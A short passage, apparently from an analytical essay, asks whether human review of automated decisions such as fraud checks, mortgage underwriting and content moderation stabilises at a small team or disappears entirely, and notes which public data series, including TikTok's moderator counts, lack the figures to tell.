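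The number of reviews could fall steeply and still level off with a small team of auditors in place. The strongest evidence that review can end completely would be a company that went through a new type of fraud or a recession with no human audits, while losses it couldn't hide, such as card disputes, stayed within its limits. If the company instead brought people back to review cases, the fall to zero would have been temporary.

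None of the main public data series has all the figures needed to tell whether review settles at a stable level or falls to zero. The merchant survey reports review rates but not the number of orders reviewed, and the US mortgage data record decisions but not underwriters' hours. TikTok publishes its number of moderators, which fell by 41% in two years while its EU audience grew. It doesn't say how many posts they examined, so the cuts could lead either to a smaller permanent team or to none.
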